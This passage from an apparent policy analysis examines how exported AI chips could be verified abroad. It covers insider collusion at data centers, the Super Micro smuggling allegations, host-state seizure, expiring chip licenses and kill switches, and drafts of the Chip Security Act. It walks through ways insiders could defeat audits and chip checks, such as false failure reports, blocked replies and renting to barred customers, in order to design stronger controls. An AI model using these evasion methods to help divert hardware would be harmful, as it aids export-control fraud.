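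Chip attestation would have exposed the replicas at once if the auditor had insisted on switching them on. A remote check would have been less conclusive, because the servers were supposedly in a warehouse, where nobody would expect them to reply. But a deadline for each chip's first reply would have made it hard for Company-1 to explain why the servers were still offline. If it had all the data-center space in its leases, they should have been running there within weeks.

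### Four forms of collusion

Suppose a US cloud company has 100,000 registered chips at its data center in Abu Dhabi, and some senior staff decide to help a barred customer. They could do so in at least four ways.

| What the insiders do | What the operator reports | What the chips' replies show | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove chips but list them as present | A full inventory | No reply, or one that is too slow | Repeated, unannounced counts |
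| Write off working chips as broken | A fault for each chip | No reply, as expected | The manufacturer's count of returned parts |
| Move chips to a partner's building nearby | A full inventory | Valid, fast replies | A sealed landmark in the hall, or an inspector |
| Let a barred customer use chips in place | A permitted customer | Valid, fast replies | Payment records, a customer audit or a witness |

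Chip evidence is most useful when insiders remove chips but still list them in the inventory. If 1,000 chips go to China, the operator can report a full site, but the chips can't reply fast enough to appear to be in Abu Dhabi. Unless the insiders had copied the chips' keys, they would have to explain the missing replies. They could blame a network fault or maintenance after one count, but after several they would need a reason why the chips never reply.

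Insiders could explain the diverted chips' silence by reporting them as broken. About 450 replacements are expected in a year, so adding 1,000 false failures in one year would be conspicuous. Spreading them over five years would add only 200 a year, for a total of about 650, which is still plausible given how small the study of failure rates is. The chips' silence would match the operator's report, so both layers would support the same false conclusion.

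Comparing returned chips with reported failures would expose the fraud, because the manufacturer would receive only 450 chips for 650 failures. The insiders might claim to have destroyed the other 200 on site for security reasons, so the operator shouldn't choose who witnesses the destruction of failed chips.

Moving chips to a partner's building a few kilometers away avoids both problems, because the chips keep working and still pass a city-level location check. The checks may be most likely to detect the diversion during the move. If moving 500 chips took six hours, a single daily check at a random time would have a one-in-four chance of finding them all offline. Even then, the operator could call it maintenance. Hourly checks would reveal the gap every time, but they would also detect many more innocent outages to investigate. It would be much simpler for an inspector to ask to see a random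 sample of the chips afterwards.

If the insiders let a barred customer use the chips where they are, even accurate identity and location checks will not detect it, and the operator controls the records that would reveal the customer. This is also the most convenient option for the insiders, because they have nothing to ship, no missing parts to explain, and can close the customer's account before an inspector arrives.

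More advanced chip hardware could help in some cases, for example by reporting how long each chip had been busy. Suppose the 100,000 chips reported 50 million busy hours in a 30-day month, but the operator's bills and its own internal use accounted for only 43 million. The other 7 million hours, equivalent to almost 10,000 chips running all month, would need an explanation. But the comparison would fail if the insiders billed the barred customer under another name. Shao is accused of doing something similar with hardware, using companies he owned to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China.

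Better chip checks may therefore shift collusion from smuggling toward illicit rental. That would still be an improvement, because a smuggled chip can work in China for years, while a US company can cut off a customer the day it learns who the customer is. The customer would, however, keep any model it had already trained.

### When one party can defeat both layers

Adding chip checks to custody checks helps most when the two fail for different reasons. Suppose, purely for illustration, that custody checks miss 20% of diversion cases and chip checks miss 10%. If the failures are independent, both layers miss:

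0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2% of cases

Now suppose that in 5% of cases one party can defeat both layers, for example because it writes the inventory and also controls the chips' replies. Both layers miss all of those cases. If the original miss rates still apply to the other 95%, the total is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.069, or 6.9% of cases

So a shared weakness in 5% of cases more than triples the number of cases that both layers miss. Better chip checks would help only a little. If they became ten times as good and missed only 1% of the remaining cases, the share that both layers miss would fall from 6.9% to about 5.2%. Keeping the same chip checks but reducing the shared weakness from 5% of cases to 1% would lower that share to about 3%.

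Nobody has measured these rates for real data centers, and the 5% could be far too low for an operator that designs its own chips. The Super Micro allegations suggest how several checks can share a weakness. The company had shipping documents, compliance holds, audits and serial numbers, but the same small group allegedly forged the documents, fought the holds, arranged an auditor and moved the serial numbers. Another check that the same people could influence would have achieved very little.

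### Which parts of the evidence the operator controls

Chip evidence comes from hardware in the operator's building and travels over the operator's network, so it isn't automatically independent of the operator, who might interfere with it at several points.

| Part of the evidence | What colluding staff could do | Outside role that would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Block or delay challenges | A telecom company with its own line into the site |
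| Host software | Drop a chip's replies | An inspector who connects directly to the server |
| Timing of checks | Bring chips back for a scheduled count | A third party that picks the times |
| Physical access | Move chips or try to copy their keys | Inspectors who examine seals and sampled chips |
| Registry entries | Invent failures and transfers | BIS, with confirmation from the manufacturer |
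| Keys of chips it designed | Certify chips that don't exist | An outside party that records keys at the factory |

Blocking chips' replies is a far easier way for an operator to cheat than forging them, unless the operator issued the chips' keys itself. If missing replies had no consequences, the operator could get around the cryptography by unplugging a cable. BIS can make blocking less attractive by requiring the operator to explain every missing reply, with an inspection if the explanation is late or unconvincing.

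Outside auditors can lose their independence. The Super Micro case allegedly involved both a "friendly" auditor and a distracted one, and the same problems could arise under Grunewald's proposal that importers hire accredited private auditors. It would be safer if the importer paid a fee and BIS assigned the auditor, changing the firm every year or two. The auditor should also choose the sample on the day of the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald add that inspectors should check the identity of everyone who meets them against a list submitted beforehand, which might have caught the supposed law-firm assistant.

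The manufacturer is the natural outside source of evidence on returned parts and certificates, but its ties to customers can raise doubts. Jensen Huang has acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which continued after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its do-not-ship list. The new charges do not accuse Huang or Nvidia of direct involvement, and the listing suggests that Nvidia's controls had some effect. Still, BIS should receive the manufacturer's evidence directly, including its list of returned parts, rather than rely on the manufacturer's conclusions about a customer.

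Honest employees are another source of evidence that colluding managers can't fully control. Moving 1,000 chips takes technicians, drivers and someone to edit the inventory. A technician who saw working chips leave on a truck could tell BIS. Chip evidence would help BIS check the tip, because the agency could challenge the chips the same day instead of sending an inspector to ask the managers whether it was true.

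### Does a large US company have too much to lose?

The main argument against this effort is that a large US cloud company would be foolish to collude. It has valuable business at home, executives whom US prosecutors can arrest and a constant need for new chips. Suppose helping a smuggler would earn the company $50 million, while exposure would cost it $20 billion in penalties, lost sales and market value. With these invented figures, collusion would lose money on average if the chance of exposure were above 0.25%. A front company in Malaysia that exists only to buy chips has far less to lose.

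This is a strong argument when the decision is made by the whole company. It also explains why BIS might reasonably let a big cloud company hold more chips than a little-known reseller. But it depends on some chance of exposure, which may be small if BIS's only evidence is the company's own report. Independent chip checks would raise that chance and strengthen the company's incentive not to divert chips.

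An individual's incentives can also differ from the company's, because the company bears most of the harm from a scandal while a manager may collect a bonus for the sale. But if the allegations are true, even large personal risks did not deter Liaw. He owned nearly half a billion dollars' worth of Super Micro shares, according to Tom's Hardware, and their 12% fall on the news of the charges would have cost him almost $60 million on paper. One of the charges carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

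Super Micro had already been in trouble over exports to Iran (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*), and that did not prevent the alleged scheme. The case shows that prosecutors can find serious allegations to bring against senior people at an established US company. But this is only one company, and a server maker that depends on hardware sales is under different pressures from a large cloud company with many other sources of income, so it would be wrong to conclude that Google or Microsoft is likely to behave the same way.

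Super Micro's defense is that it was deceived. If so, better evidence would have helped the company as well as the government. It would also help a cloud company whose head office is honest but whose regional unit is not. Companies that expect to be cleared have good reason to accept chip checks if the cost is modest and the results stay confidential.

Deliberate collusion by head office is probably much rarer, but it also makes the operator's promises least reliable. BIS might hesitate to punish a company that the US government depends on for computing. It could refuse to license the company's next data center, but cutting off existing customers would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. A company that understood this might take the threat of punishment less seriously.

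Incentives are least reliable against remote use. A barred customer that rents through a respectable-looking intermediary pays its bills and leaves every chip in its rack. A manager can let this happen by not asking who is behind the account, and nobody at the operator has to forge an inventory or bribe an auditor. US export rules forbid companies from ignoring warning signs in this way, but investigators have to prove what the managers knew, which a signed reply from a chip cannot show. In the new indictment, prosecutors quote text messages as evidence of knowledge, including one in which Liaw allegedly told Sun that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

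## What protection remains if the host state takes over the facility?

An operator can lose control of its chips even if its staff do nothing wrong. The host state, the country where the data center is located, has police, courts and an army, and a cloud company's guards can't hold them off. In an open seizure, the state sends in its own people and shuts the operator out. In quiet coercion, the operator still appears to run the facility with its own staff, but the state tells them what to do and forbids them to talk about it.

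Neither seizure nor coercion looks likely in the Gulf at present, since a government that seized American chips could expect to receive no more. But chips stay in use for years, and relations between governments can change faster than that. In Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*, the analyst Sam Winter-Levy notes that Washington could withdraw export licenses, and that Gulf states could respond by stopping payments, going back to Chinese suppliers or even trying to seize the chips. Coercion may also be legal in the host state. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that governments, including close allies, may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations.

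### What the checks would show

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the host state took over the Abu Dhabi site with 100,000 chips.

| | Days before | The day itself | Weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open seizure: custody | Accurate reports | Staff lose access and call head office | No reports, or reports from the state |
| Open seizure: attestation | Valid replies | Valid replies until someone cuts the network | Valid replies or silence |
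| Open seizure: location | Pass | Pass or silence | Pass or silence |
| Quiet coercion: custody | Accurate reports | Staff receive orders and a warning | Normal-looking reports that omit the new user |
| Quiet coercion: attestation | Valid replies | Valid replies | Valid replies |
| Quiet coercion: location | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Seized chips pass every check for as long as the state leaves them connected, because they have the same keys, run the same firmware and are the same distance from the landmark servers as before. If the state disconnects them, they stop responding to the checks, but the checks aren't needed to detect an open seizure because the operator's locked-out employees will already have called head office.

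Chip evidence still has some use after a takeover. The chip registry lists which chips the operator has lost. If the state sold 10,000 of them and a buyer connected some to the internet, replies to location checks could show where those chips had gone. If the two governments settled their dispute, an inspector could use the registry to check that every chip had been returned.

Quiet coercion is much harder to notice. A ministry might order the local manager to let a state-owned company use 20,000 chips under an existing customer's name. The inventory would still be correct and the chips' replies would still be genuine. The coercion would be discovered only if someone reported it or head office spotted the change in its own customer and login records.

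O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between covert and open adversaries. A covert adversary will spend a lot to defeat a security mechanism but wants to avoid being caught, while an open one doesn't care who finds out. A state that relies on quiet coercion wants to keep it secret, so seals and surprise inspections may deter it. After an open seizure, these measures no longer matter, and the licensing government's remaining option is to stop the state from using the chips.

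### Leased aircraft in Russia

Russia recently kept expensive foreign equipment even though everyone knew who owned it and where it was. In 2022, sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine forced Western leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines. Russia kept hundreds of the planes and let its airlines keep flying them. According to Yehaiten (2026), in *Pourquoi la Russie refuse de rendre plus de 200 Airbus et Boeing*, it still holds over 200 Western-owned Airbus and Boeing aircraft more than four years later, and a new decision in Moscow could prolong the dispute.

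The owners have had more success recovering money than aircraft, but even that has been slow. The insurers Chubb and Fidelis paid the leasing company AerCap $57.6 million and $240 million respectively. In May 2026 the two insurers lost a London case over their attempt to recover around $340 million (Corry 2026, *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*). Other leasing companies are still in court. Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* describes another trial, in which reinsurers argue that Russian law bars leasing companies from claiming directly under insurance that the airlines arranged.

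A chip's owner would be in a weaker position than an airliner's owner, because a seized chip can work for years without leaving the building, while a seized airliner risks being impounded whenever it flies abroad. Chips also lose their value faster than planes. After four years of litigation, the owner might win back hardware that nobody wanted, because the host state would have used it during its best years.

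### Treaties and digital embassies

Foreign companies in the Gulf often don't fully control the sites that house their servers. Covington's *Tips for US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) allows full foreign ownership of companies in its free zones but may restrict it in some sectors elsewhere. Most data-center developments rely on long-term rights to use the land, so a US cloud company could own every chip in a data center without owning the land beneath it.

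A state can also gain control by changing the rules. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns investors that a host state may rewrite its energy, data or national-security regulations once they have spent their capital and can no longer move the asset. For example, a new law might require a local company to administer the machines, and the operator would have little leverage to oppose it.

Investment treaties commonly let a foreign investor seek compensation from an international tribunal after an expropriation. That raises the cost of a seizure and may discourage one. But tribunals usually award money, which would not protect the United States from whatever the host state did with the chips in the meantime.

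The UAE and Saudi Arabia have proposed "digital embassies", which would let foreign governments and companies keep their data and systems under their own national laws, wherever the machines are. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* presents these mainly as a way to avoid regulatory hurdles. They could also help against quiet coercion by giving managers legal grounds to refuse improper orders. For export control, such an agreement would need to cover the chips as well as the data, give US inspectors access and let the operator remove its hardware, but even then it couldn't stop a government that had decided to break it.

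### Gulf data centers in wartime

An agreement with the host state also does not protect the facility from attacks by another country. In March 2026, soon after the start of the Iran war, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, AWS said it could not restore access to resources and data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon urged customers with work in the affected regions to move it elsewhere.

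The emergency also showed how much control local authorities have over a foreign company's site. On its status page, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, AWS said that the fire department had shut off the power and generators at one UAE facility and that it was waiting for permission to restore power. This was a normal response to a fire, but a government could use the same powers to keep a company out of its own building for days.

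In a war, chips may also stop responding because of damage rather than theft. If a strike disabled the Abu Dhabi site, BIS would lose contact with all 100,000 chips and couldn't tell which had been destroyed and which had been taken. It would need an inspector to check the wreckage against the registry as soon as the site was safe. Until then, the registry should list the chips as missing rather than destroyed, so that a later reply from any of them would raise an alarm.

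The UAE is reconsidering its largest AI project, a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the campus will probably become a network of sites around the country, some of them underground and protected by air defenses. Officials are considering storing the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. In April, Iran released a video with a map of the campus's first phase, a $30 billion computing cluster called Stargate UAE, which is under construction near an air base that hosts US troops.

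Spreading the chips across more sites would protect them better against missiles but make custody harder to check. Ten sites would need ten sets of guards, internal landmarks and inspections. A government is also unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors into a mountain that holds its military data. G42, the local partner leading the project, is controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, who is the president's brother. An American manager there might find it hard to tell a business partner's request from a government order.

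### How an expiring usage license works

Neither law nor chip evidence can get seized chips back, so the US government would want a way to make them useless. The "offline licensing" mentioned in the first section would do this with usage licenses, signed digital files that expire and must be replaced for a chip to keep working at full speed. These are unrelated to the export licenses that BIS grants to companies.

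*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version that works as follows:

1. The regulator creates a small file that names one chip, gives the license a number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the steady ticks that pace a processor's work. It signs the file with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key. It also checks that the license is meant for this chip and has a higher number than the last one it used.
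3. The chip records the license number, so nobody can use the same file twice, and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

The regulator can shut the facility down by ceasing to issue licenses, so it doesn't have to send a shutdown command, which a host state could easily block. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go.

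The firmware version is the quickest to introduce because it relies on security hardware that advanced chips already have, but an attacker may need to defeat only one mechanism. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each new chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation and needs its own license to keep performing it. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip.

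In Petrie's design, each block picks a random number, and a license is valid only for that number. Each block also starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. If the operator's staff managed to cut the power as soldiers arrived, the chips would lose whatever allowance they had left, and old licenses wouldn't restart them. Unplugging the chips to move them would have the same effect, so the state would have to leave them where they were.

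Neither version is in general use for export control. Some of the parts exist. Intel, for example, already sells processors with functions that stay locked until the customer buys a license. But Ansari lists both embedded off-switches and remote disablement as mechanisms that still need research and development. A chip exported from the United States without the feature may get it later through a firmware update, if the operator agrees to install one, but Petrie's security blocks can't be added to a finished chip.

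### The first 30 days after a seizure

Suppose all 100,000 chips have 30-day licenses, and each renews when its old one runs out. The renewal dates are spread randomly over the month. On the day of the seizure, some chips have just renewed and others are about to expire, so the time left ranges evenly from 0 to 30 days. The average is:

(0 + 30) ÷ 2 = 15 days

If the US government stops all renewals that day, about 66,700 chips are still running after 10 days, 50,000 after 15, 33,300 after 20 and none after 30. Random renewal dates matter because the state can choose when to seize the facility. If every chip renewed on the first of the month, a seizure on the second would give the state nearly 30 days of use from all of them.

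That is still a great deal of computing. With the figures used earlier, a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilization, 100,000 chips running for an average of 15 days perform about 5 × 10^25 operations. For comparison, Ansari notes that EU law presumes a general-purpose model to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25. Shorter licenses would leave the state with less:

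| License length | Average time left | Computing left at the site | Renewals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 5 × 10^25 operations | 3,300 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 1.2 × 10^25 operations | 14,300 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1.7 × 10^24 operations | 100,000 |

Spare licenses would weaken the protection. The firmware proposal suggests storing several on the chip to avoid interruptions, but one unused 30-day license per chip would triple the average computing time left, from 15 days to 45. If the meter kept its value without power, the state could also spread the allowance over a longer period by switching chips off when it didn't need them, though it would not get any more computing.

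Advance warning would help. If the US government had stopped renewals 10 days before the seizure, a third of the chips would have halted by then, and the average time left across the whole site would be 6.7 days. But stopping renewals early would mean shutting down a partner's data center on suspicion, and it might provoke a seizure.

### What the operator can withhold today

Without expiring licenses, the operator still has several ways to make a seized data center less useful.

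The operator can keep important secrets outside the country. The data on the site's disks would be encrypted, and each server would request its key from head office when it started up. After a seizure, head office would refuse these requests and cancel the local administrators' passwords. It would also shut down any machine it could still reach, since a running server keeps its key in memory. Someone at head office has to decide whether to release keys, because seized chips still pass attestation and an automatic rule that relied on attestation alone would give them keys.

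This protects customers' data and the AI models stored at the site, which may be worth more than the hardware, but the state could still use the chips. Its engineers could erase the disks and install their own software. They might need weeks to get a cluster of this size running well again, but they would not have to break any cryptographic protection.

Withholding firmware updates and spare parts works even more slowly. With about 450 failures a year, the site would still have more than 98% of its chips after three years. Power supplies and cooling equipment also wear out, but are easier to buy elsewhere. Russian airlines kept many of their leased planes flying without official support from Airbus or Boeing, and aircraft need far more maintenance than chips do. Revoking the chips' certificates wouldn't stop the chips from running either, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of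 attestation.

Removing the chips would keep the host state from using them, but only if the operator acted early. Brookings notes that chips such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle. But 100,000 of them, in eight-chip servers of about 130 kg each, would weigh more than 1,600 tonnes. If a team needed half an hour to unplug and pack one server, 50 teams working around the clock would take over five days. The host state would notice and could stop the shipment at its airports.

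Destroying the chips on site would be faster, but it would put local employees at risk of arrest or worse, and an operator shouldn't rely on their willingness to do it. A tamper-detecting enclosure could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it. This wouldn't endanger staff, but it would work only if the state tried to open the hardware.

| Measure | Available now? | What the state could still do |
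|---|---|---|
| Keep keys and control software abroad | Yes | Erase the machines and use the chips |
| Withhold firmware and parts | Yes | Run the chips for years with few losses |
| Remove the chips | Yes, with enough warning | Block the roads and airports |
| Destroy the chips by hand | Yes, at great risk to staff | Use whatever survives |
| Expiring license in firmware | Not yet in use, but could build on existing hardware | Look for a flaw that unlocks every chip |
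| Expiring license in security blocks | No, needs new chips | Try to unlock chips one at a time |
| Enclosure that disables a chip | No, needs new hardware | Use the chip without opening it |

### The dispute over kill switches

Critics have serious objections to any mechanism of this kind, which they call a kill switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that criminals or hostile states could exploit it to disable American chips everywhere, including in hospitals and critical infrastructure. The Center compares the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. An AT&T researcher found a major flaw in the device a year later, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

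The point about hidden flaws still holds, even though the Clipper chip gave the government access to private communications and a usage license doesn't need to reveal any data. In Petrie's design, the chip contains only a public key, so attackers can't extract a secret from it, but they could target the regulator's signing key. A thief who copied that key could issue unlimited licenses, and someone who destroyed every copy could eventually shut down every chip that depended on it. Petrie proposes backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must approve each use of a key. Separate keys are particularly important because the public key is wired permanently into the chip, so if a signing key were stolen, the regulator couldn't switch chips already sold to a new one.

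Host states object even to a switch that works as intended. Larry Ellison of Oracle, a partner in Stargate UAE, says the project will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to advanced AI models. Few governments would want Washington to be able to turn off that access during a trade dispute. Ansari considers this, rather than any technical problem, the main obstacle to remote disablement. Buyers who share this concern could turn to Chinese suppliers.

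Sharing control could make the arrangement more acceptable. Suppose each renewal needed signatures from three of five parties: the US government, the chip's manufacturer, the operator, a neutral government and the host state. The United States could not shut the site down alone, and after a seizure the host state would need two others to keep it running. But the manufacturer and operator would probably follow US orders, so a suspicious host might demand that more of the signatories be neutral. Ansari notes that nobody has yet designed such a system in detail.

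Throttling the chips would do less damage than stopping them. In one proposal Ansari describes, a chip whose license has expired runs at 1% of its normal performance. All 100,000 chips would then do about as much work as 1,000 normal ones, perhaps enough to keep a few essential services going but not to train a leading model.

Licenses could also run out by accident. CSIS reports that damage to four undersea cables in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. If the Abu Dhabi site lost its connection for three days, and its chips renewed only on the day their 30-day licenses expired, a tenth of them would stop. Renewing three days early would prevent this. Each new license would add 30 days to the three remaining, so after a seizure the chips would keep working for 3 to 33 days, with an average of 18 days instead of 15.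 Petrie also suggests sending licenses by satellite or carrying them in on a storage device.

Power failures are a harder problem for Petrie's design. Chips with his security blocks lose their allowances when the power is cut. This feature helps most during a seizure, but it would also slow an honest operator's recovery from an outage. When the UAE fire department cut the electricity in March, each of these chips would have needed new licenses before it could restart, adding to the operator's work during a war.

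A state with time and good laboratories might defeat the mechanism completely. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga would use such mechanisms to allow more exports to allies and neutral countries, but not to China or Russia, because a determined state might get around them. But a takeover turns a friendly host into the kind of opponent he excludes. Petrie designed his system mainly against a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion, and treats a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as a more ambitious test.

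Still, imperfect protection can be worth having. If the state's engineers needed a day to unlock each chip, ten laboratories would unlock 3,650 in a year, less than 4% of the site's chips, while the rest grew obsolete. A firmware flaw that let them unlock every chip with the same software would be far worse. That risk is the best argument for building the mechanism into new chips, even though a firmware version could be ready sooner.

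### Renewing licenses under quiet coercion

All of this assumes that the US government knows it should stop renewing the licenses. If the ministry coerced the operator quietly, the US government wouldn't know, because the operator's reports would look normal. The 20,000 chips that the ministry had taken for its own company would go on receiving licenses, perhaps for years.

Head office might not want to correct them. Brookings warns that a host state gains leverage that is hard to undo once expensive infrastructure depends on it. A company with billions of dollars invested in the country could persuade itself that one unusual customer was not worth a confrontation.

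BIS could make renewal depend on a check that the host state could only block openly, such as a monthly visit by an inspector who chooses some racks and compares their use with customer records held outside the country. If the state turned the inspector away, renewals would stop after a short grace period. Employees could also rotate out of the country regularly and speak to BIS privately while abroad. Local staff with families in Abu Dhabi would still have good reason to keep quiet, so some of the people with access to customer records should be foreigners who can leave.

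## Do current laws and proposals require one layer or both?

US export rules now rely on the operator, most clearly in the five countries where the November 2026 rule lets US-headquartered companies receive chips without a license. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would originally have required location verification for every exported AI chip. Later versions would let the Commerce Department accept a statement from the operator instead.

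### The bill's path through Congress

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the act in the House on May 15, 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, was among them, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text in March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered the act as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

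By mid-July, lawmakers were moving to put three export-control measures into the defense bill, and the Chinese government had denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House approved its version of the bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*). In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still described the three measures as slated only for "possible inclusion" in the final bill.

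The measures' chances improved on December 3, when Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. As of December 4, the act was not yet law, and leaders had not released the final text, which may differ from Huizenga's June amendment.

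The other two measures would limit what companies may sell. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Only the Chip Security Act covers how BIS would check on chips already abroad.

### From one method to four

The original text of Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export. It made no exception for trusted operators, so a large US cloud company and a new reseller in Malaysia would have faced the same rule.

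Two months later, a replacement draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), expanded the definition of a "chip security mechanism" to include methods that need nothing from the chip. The June 2026 version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept this approach. It lists four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
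- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another reliable entity that all the chips are accounted for
- timed location checks through a trusted landmark server
- other mechanisms, or combinations of mechanisms, that give Commerce significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The word before the last item is "or". The amendment calls the company's statement an "attestation", although no chip signs anything.

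| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Operator statements listed? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the operator must control | No such condition | The chips and their operation | Also their repair and disposal |
| Who can sign | Nobody | A US-headquartered company or its subsidiary | Also an entity that Commerce finds reliable |
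| Duty to report problems | Mandatory | Mandatory | Left to Commerce |
| Government record of chips | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Adding repair and disposal closed a gap, because chips leave an operator's racks when they fail or are retired. But the repair condition covers only work that the operator does itself or directly supervises, so it seems not to cover a failed chip that goes back to Nvidia. The operator would still have to account for that chip in its total.

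Commerce can accept a statement from any entity it considers reliable, but the condition about continuous control mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries. Read literally, the wording might not require a reliable foreign company to certify continuous control. That is probably a drafting mistake, and Commerce could correct it in its regulations.

### Complying without chip evidence

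If the June wording becomes law and Commerce accepts operator statements from the United Arab Emirates, the US cloud company with 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi would certify that it keeps continuous control of them. It might then send Commerce a statement twice a year that all 100,000 are accounted for. Landmark servers would not time the chips' replies, and inspectors would not have to visit.

Head office could sign that statement in good faith even if a regional manager had diverted 1,000 of the chips and falsified the inventory. Under the amendment, a breach of the act would count as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export-control statute. A company that lied could therefore face that statute's penalties, but only if BIS discovered the lie.

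Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, described part of their purpose by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", as Faisal reports. Her statement fits the May 2025 bill better than the June 2026 amendment, which would let a chip leave untagged if its operator vouched for it.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also reads the March committee version as requiring only one of about four options, with Commerce deciding which. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the bill's text supports this reading. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would give a dishonest company time to prepare. Commerce could solve this by requiring unannounced visits, but the definition does not oblige it to.

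A headquarters in the United States is weak evidence that a company is trustworthy. The more important safeguard is that Commerce must determine that the company "verifiably certifies" its control of the chips, a phrase the amendment doesn't define. Commerce might accept a signed letter and a description of the company's security procedures. It could also decide that an outsider must be able to check the certification, and ask for timed replies from the chips as the check.

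### What Commerce could still require

Commerce could still require more than one of the listed alternatives. The fourth item expressly includes combinations, and the amendment lets Commerce vary the mechanisms by region and by party according to the risk of diversion. For example, it could accept statements alone from a US cloud company in Ireland but require both statements and timed replies from the same company in the Gulf. A little-known reseller in Malaysia might need timed replies and an audit.

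Commerce would have to plan for this early, because within 210 days of enactment it must send Congress a report recommending a set of mechanisms. The main requirement applies only "to the extent consistent with" those recommendations, whereas the March version that Rehman quotes applied it "to the maximum extent practicable". If the report recommended only operator statements for US cloud companies, a later rule that also required chip evidence from them would be easier to challenge.

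The requirement also targets a narrow kind of diversion. A mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another country that Commerce names. If a local partner in Abu Dhabi moved 500 chips to a data center 5 km away, the chips would not have reached such a destination. Ordinary export rules could still make the move illegal, but the mechanisms might not be designed to detect it. The May 2025 bill covered this case better because it required license holders to report credible information that a chip was in an unapproved location or with an unapproved user.

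The host country's laws could also affect the choice. Commerce must propose how the rules would apply in countries that restrict data transfers abroad, and must offer flexibility where those laws call for a different approach. Timed checks need little more than a chip's identity and the delay of its reply, so a government would have a weak case for blocking them on privacy grounds, though it would have a better case against sending customer records to Washington.

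Commerce could also waive the requirements, but only if it found that the mechanisms put an undue burden on US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis.

### Deadlines and later upgrades

If the act became law on December 31, 2026, with the June wording, the deadlines would be as follows:

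| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Report recommending mechanisms | July 29, 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | September 27, 2027 |
| Final rule and main requirement | December 31, 2027 |
| First assessment of possible upgrades | December 31, 2028 |
| Any upgrades resulting from that assessment | End of 2030 |

Under the May 2025 bill's 180-day limit, the main requirement would have been due by June 29, 2027. Rehman considers the longer deadlines far too slow and suspects that industry pressure caused the change. But these deadlines are maximums, and there is good reason to consult cloud companies before writing rules for equipment they operate. The longer wait matters most for smuggling, which is already happening on a large scale.

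The provisions for additional mechanisms have become weaker. The May 2025 bill would have required Commerce to study ways to verify what chips were computing and to change how illegally acquired chips worked. The June amendment mentions neither, though it lets Commerce examine any other method it considers appropriate. The original bill would also have made Commerce require any additional mechanism it found appropriate, while the amendment makes this optional.

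### Missing replies and the record of chips

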